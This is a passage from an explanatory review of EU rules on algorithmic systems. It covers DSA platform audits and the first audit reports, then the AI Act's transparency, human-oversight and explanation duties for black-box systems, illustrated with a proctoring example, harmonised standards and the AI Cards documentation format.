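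The designs can build on one another. Users might report that a video app seems to push dieting content at teenagers, and designers might find that autoplay keeps them watching. Researchers could then use reverse engineering to learn which actions change the feed, so they know what to hold constant when they measure the harm.

FairLens audits a model but leaves out the doctors who would use it, so it does not fit easily among the four. Panigutti and her co-authors distinguish platform audits from research on fairness and explainable AI, which often tests a model on its own in controlled conditions. They wanted studies of algorithms operating inside a service, where users and design also affect the outcome.

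### Sorting audits by purpose

Earlier surveys had mostly classified audits by how researchers got their data. Researchers could use a platform's official data interface, copy information from web pages, question users or ask them to donate their data. They could also run "sock puppets", fake accounts that imitate users, or "carrier puppets", which can affect real users, for instance by placing advertisements. Each method has drawbacks. The company decides what data its interface provides, and it can forbid copying or fake accounts in its terms of service. People who donate data may not be typical users, and a fake account may not behave like a person.

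Panigutti's team argue that this classification suited a time when outsiders had little access and the way they got data largely determined what they could study. Under the DSA, the same question can be studied with different data. To study harmful recommendations, a researcher might use sock puppets, a compliance auditor could use the company's testing environment, and the company could run an experiment on its own users. A classification by purpose works for all three and lets each start from the legal duty in question.

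The argument is sound, but it depends partly on data access that researchers do not yet fully have. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), significant legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research under Article 40. The available data will therefore continue to limit which studies many outsiders can carry out. The categories also overlap. The *Wall Street Journal* used automated accounts to investigate TikTok, much as Hussein and colleagues did on YouTube, yet the review treats the newspaper's work as risk-uncovering because its aim was to alert the public.

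The team acknowledge that a narrative review is less comprehensive than a systematic one. They also used only published audits, so they could not cover platforms' internal tests. This is a serious gap because those tests use the best data and the DSA's risk assessments depend on them. The team hoped the reports companies must now publish would help fill it.

### The first reports under the DSA

The early reports have only partly filled the gap. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared how 19 risk assessment and audit reports dealt with sampling, the choice of which posts or videos to check. Snapchat described daily random samples and a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way. YouTube mentioned "statistically significant samples" without giving their size, and Meta referred only to "continuous testing". The audit rules call for representative samples,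 but there is no general definition of "representative", so auditors must use their own judgement. The paper describes the DSA's audit framework as "not unambiguous" in several respects.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found similar variation in the first independent audits of four platforms. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. They checked the same legal duties in very different ways:

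| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported validating the age classification, without giving a method or accuracy | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of Commission proceedings |
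| Keep sensitive personal data out of ad targeting | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested a block on forbidden keywords |

TikTok's auditors gave it negative conclusions where they admitted that they lacked evidence, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. This gives auditors little reason to be candid, especially since the platforms choose and pay them. Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain stronger tests.

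Their remedy is to add algorithm audits with simulated users, which resemble the reverse engineering and risk-measuring designs. In their example, automated accounts posing as people aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 would watch videos on the same topics for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the minors did not see significantly fewer advertisements related to their interests, the auditors would conclude that the platform was profiling them. That result would not be enough to show profiling, because a small or noisy experiment could miss a real difference, and an advertisement may match the video on screen without any profiling of the viewer. The researchers concede that current audits of this kind are hard to replicate and that the simulated users are unrealistic.

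*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports criticism that the DSA underspecifies the term "systemic risk", and that this vagueness raises a constitutional question about how much political discretion the law grants and to whom. Researchers could measure exactly how far YouTube's recommendations spread misinformation and still have no agreed threshold at which the effect becomes a systemic risk.

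Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Click, Branch, Audit*, address part of this problem with a decision tree for assessing risks to fundamental rights. The assessor identifies the part of the platform involved, the people affected and the right at stake, then judges whether any interference with that right is justified and how severe, lasting and reversible it is. The team developed the tree in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two invented users as test cases. The tree makes an assessor's reasoning easier to check, but two careful assessors could still disagree about how severe a harm is.

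## What the AI Act asks of opaque systems

The AI Act sets strict requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that scores borrowers or monitors students during exams. Many of these systems are black boxes, so the companies that build them need to know whether the Act allows this. Panigutti and ten co-authors addressed this question in 2023 in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*.

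### The dispute over black boxes

Commentators disagreed about what the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act meant for black boxes. Some argued that companies would have to replace them with transparent models in high-risk uses. Others thought companies could keep them and use XAI techniques to help comply.

Much of the dispute concerned Articles 13 and 14 of the proposal. Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. "Users" meant those who operate the system, such as a bank or a hospital, not the borrowers or patients it affects. Article 14, on human oversight, required that the people in charge be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it.

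The consequences depend on how strictly one reads the word "interpret". If it meant tracing completely how a system processed its data, nobody could use a black box for a high-risk purpose. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) rejects this reading because the proposal referred to helping users interpret the output through documentation and instructions. The paper adds that excluding deep neural networks from fields such as healthcare might unduly hinder innovation. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) finds explainability obligations in both articles but ties them to compliance, so that a system must be explainable enough for its provider, and if necessary the authorities, to check that it meets the law.

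Panigutti and her co-authors argue that the Act neither requires XAI nor bans black boxes. In their view, it pursues its aims through transparency, including documentation, and through human oversight. A company could therefore sell a high-risk black box without any XAI method, as long as its documentation and oversight measures let people use and control the system properly.

They also point out that XAI is still the subject of intense research and has technical limitations. Panigutti's own methods have some of these limitations, since their rules can misrepresent the black box or change from one run to the next. According to the 2022 paper on adversarial contexts, several explanations may also fit the same prediction, and a company in a dispute with a customer has an interest in choosing the one that suits it best. Requiring companies to use XAI would do little to prevent this.

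Panigutti worked for the Commission, which had written the proposal. The paper is therefore a well-informed but hardly neutral guide to what the Act was meant to do. The EU's courts will ultimately decide what Articles 13 and 14 mean.

### Does oversight need explanations anyway?

The Act's duties might be impossible to meet without XAI, even if the Act does not mention it. In *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), Gyevnar and colleagues read Article 13 as an explainability requirement and take the "interpretation tools and methods" in Article 14 to include XAI. The gap in their title is between the law, which treats transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, and XAI research, which often treats it as an end in itself. An explanation can therefore be technically faithful without helping anyone supervise a system or challenge its results.

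CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a Brussels think tank on regulation, points out that the documentation and instructions the proposal required give a global explanation, which describes the system as a whole. The proposal did not expressly require local explanations, which cover a particular output. The report adds that Article 14 may require them indirectly, because an overseer who has to interpret a particular output will generally need one.

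This is compatible with most of what Panigutti and her co-authors say. The Act can leave the method open and still require a result that, for some systems, only a local explanation can achieve. But their argument offers providers little help in working out whether their own systems are among these.

The adopted Act differs from the proposal on several of these points:

| Subject | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
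|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 13) | Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately | The same duty, but the Act now calls these users "deployers" |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Must cover the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations | Must also cover, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output |
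| Knowledge of the system (Article 14) | Overseers must "fully understand" its capacities and limitations | Overseers must "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations |
| Explanation for the person affected | None | A right to an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86) |

The new versions of Articles 13 and 14 support the 2023 paper, because they do not prescribe a technique or exclude a type of model, and operators of a black box can more plausibly claim to understand it "properly" than "fully". *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) observes that the Act does not explicitly refer to explainability and sets no tangible threshold for transparency. Article 13 still sets no such threshold, but the adopted version does mention explaining a system's output.

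### An example: software that monitors exams

Panigutti and her co-authors illustrate their argument with proctoring, the supervision of students during an exam. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024), which Panigutti also co-wrote, develops a similar example, partly inspired by this one. Its imaginary product, Proctify, analyses webcam video of a student taking an online exam. It works out the position of the student's head, the direction of their gaze and the location of points on their face. A second model uses this information to classify the student's behaviour as suspicious or not, for example if they look away from the screen or leave the room. If the behaviour is classified as suspicious, an alarm alerts a human instructor, who decides what to do.

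In its risk assessment, the provider finds that Proctify may be less accurate for students with darker skin and may raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses. It also makes more mistakes about students whose health problems or disabilities affect their facial behaviour. Instructors may also rely on it too much. The provider responds with more representative data, frequent accuracy tests, expert human proctors and clear rules for handling alarms. The screen shows the instructor the analysis of the student's face, but that does not explain why the second model raised the alarm.

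Proctify shows how human oversight might work without a full explanation. An instructor who receives an alarm can watch the video and see whether somebody else was in the room. But the example favours the 2023 paper's thesis, because the instructor has independent evidence. A doctor who receives a prediction of a future heart attack cannot check it by looking, and may need the system's reasons much more.

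### The right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 help the instructor but give the student no right to know why the system raised an alarm. Lawmakers added such a right late in drafting, as Article 86. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes its main provision, a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision relies on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), those effects must also harm the person's health, safety or fundamental rights.

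Annex III covers areas such as education, employment and credit, as well as systems for emergency triage. Most medical AI is high-risk because it forms part of a medical device that already needs outside approval, not because Annex III lists it. Patients would therefore generally have no Article 86 right to an explanation of a decision based on other diagnostic software. The right does not cover most of the field in which Panigutti began, where patients still depend on their doctor's professional duty to explain.

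*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) points out that the deployer must give the explanation, whereas most of the Act's other duties fall on others. This could be a problem for a university that bought its proctoring software, because it may know little about the model beyond what is in the provider's instructions.

Article 86 makes the 2023 paper's thesis matter less in practice, but does not contradict it. The right concerns the decision, which can rest on reasons other than the software's output. If an instructor watched the video and saw a second person dictating answers, the university could tell the student so, and add that the software had flagged the incident, without needing XAI. But if the university failed every student who set off more than five alarms, the alarms would be the main element of the decision, and it could hardly give a meaningful explanation without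 knowing what had caused them. It would then need a local explanation, a more transparent model or a different way of deciding.

Lawyers doubt how well the right will work. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) calls its effectiveness contested, partly because it is hard to explain what a complex model does in terms people understand. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate, and proposes "justifiable AI" and a broad interpretation of the word "explanation". An explanation can tell a borrower that frequent changes of address lowered their score without showing that this justified refusing the loan.

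The AI Act does not ban black boxes, but other EU law can be stricter and sometimes does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Where it permits such decisions, people can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. In 2022, as CERRE recounts, the EU's Court of Justice held that systems for detecting terrorist risks must use criteria set in advance and may not use machine learning, because officers could not then understand an alert well enough to spot errors, and the person affected could not challenge it effectively.

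### Choosing and testing explanations

Companies that use XAI to meet their duties have to choose a method. Nauta and colleagues listed 12 properties of a good explanation, and Fresz and colleagues added five more, drawing on legal practice. *XAI Desiderata*, a 2025 workshop paper that cites Panigutti and her co-authors on the limitations of XAI, condenses these into six and connects them to the Act and the different audiences for explanations. Such a list may help a provider reject an unsuitable method, but it cannot show that an instructor with a good explanation will recognise a false alarm.

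Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice in how to test this. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments across the many settings where people oversee AI take a lot of resources. Even an experiment with real professionals can fail to test whether they notice wrong advice, as Panigutti's study of healthcare workers did because it used only correct advice.

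*Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* (Almada, 2023) argues that disclosure should be a precondition for explanations, not an alternative to them. If companies must disclose how they developed a system and how people use it, they have fewer opportunities to manipulate the explanations. This is a good reason for the Act's emphasis on documentation, but it also suggests that documentation alone is not enough.

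### Turning duties into standards

Articles 13 and 14 describe the required results and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by other authors published in October 2024, explains the procedure. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, led by CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their committees draft it by consensus among companies, researchers and other interested groups. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they must then demonstrate compliance without this presumption.

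The Commission's formal request for AI standards, sent in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including transparency and human oversight. Panigutti had already helped to examine which existing standards might be useful. The January 2023 report by Soler Garrido and colleagues looked at documents from the standards association of the IEEE, an international engineering organisation. Several contained highly relevant technical material, and some filled important gaps that earlier studies had identified. Four months later, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) assessed the plans of the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. It found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements and that the committee already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps.

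These findings concern coverage, but a standard can cover a subject without serving the law's purpose. Golpayegani and colleagues cite JRC research that found this problem in two international standards on managing AI and its risks. One defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, without relating it to possible harm to individuals. A company could follow it carefully and still overlook the harm to a student whom its software wrongly accuses of cheating.

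The 2024 brief describes in more detail what standards on transparency and human oversight should contain. A transparency standard should specify what information providers need to supply about how a system works, where it may fail and how to understand its outputs. According to the brief, a planned international classification of transparency information could serve as a foundation if it covers risks to individuals and society. For human oversight, the options range from technical aids for understanding a system's decisions to better interfaces and staff training. A standard should set out how providers must choose measures, put them in place and test whether they work, rather than prescribe measures for every system. XAI would then be one option among several, which is similar to how Panigutti and her co-authors read the Act.

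In October 2024 committees were still drafting many of the standards, more slowly than expected, because they had trouble agreeing on what the standards should cover. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet bind providers, and no court has had a chance to test the 2023 paper's reading of them.

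### AI Cards

Documentation is central to that reading, but Golpayegani and colleagues noticed that the Commission's draft request did not include a standard for documenting AI systems. *AI Cards* proposes a format that builds on Article 11 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation before they sell a system and to keep it up to date.

The documentation is hard to write, partly because a system often contains data or models from other companies, which may regard the details as confidential. Some risks also become apparent only when people start to use the system. The provider must update the documentation after a "substantial modification", and it is not always clear which changes count.

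An AI Card is a summary of one use of one system, with nine sections:

- general information
- intended use
- key components
- data processing
- human involvement
- risk profile
- quality
- planned changes
- regulations and certification

The section on human involvement is the most relevant to oversight. It records whether the people who use the system and those subject to it know that AI is involved, and how much control they have over the output, such as whether they can opt out or challenge, correct or reverse a result.

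Each card also has a machine-readable version, which uses a fixed vocabulary and records how the pieces of information are connected. An authority could search many cards for systems whose providers list no measure against discrimination, and a buyer could compare products. When a provider replaces a safeguard, it can update the relevant entry without rewriting the whole card.

The team asked 23 master's students on courses in data protection, law and AI what they thought of the format. Some already held notable positions in companies, public bodies or campaign groups. They gave it an average usability score of 66.3 out of 100, slightly below the 68 that usability researchers often treat as average. The students agreed that the cards would help with compliance checks, but four did not think them valuable for communicating with the public. The survey measured opinions after a presentation,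 so it does not show whether a provider could complete a card accurately or an inspector could use one to find a fault. A provider can state on a card that it took a transparency measure, but an inspector would need the underlying documentation and tests to judge whether the measure works.
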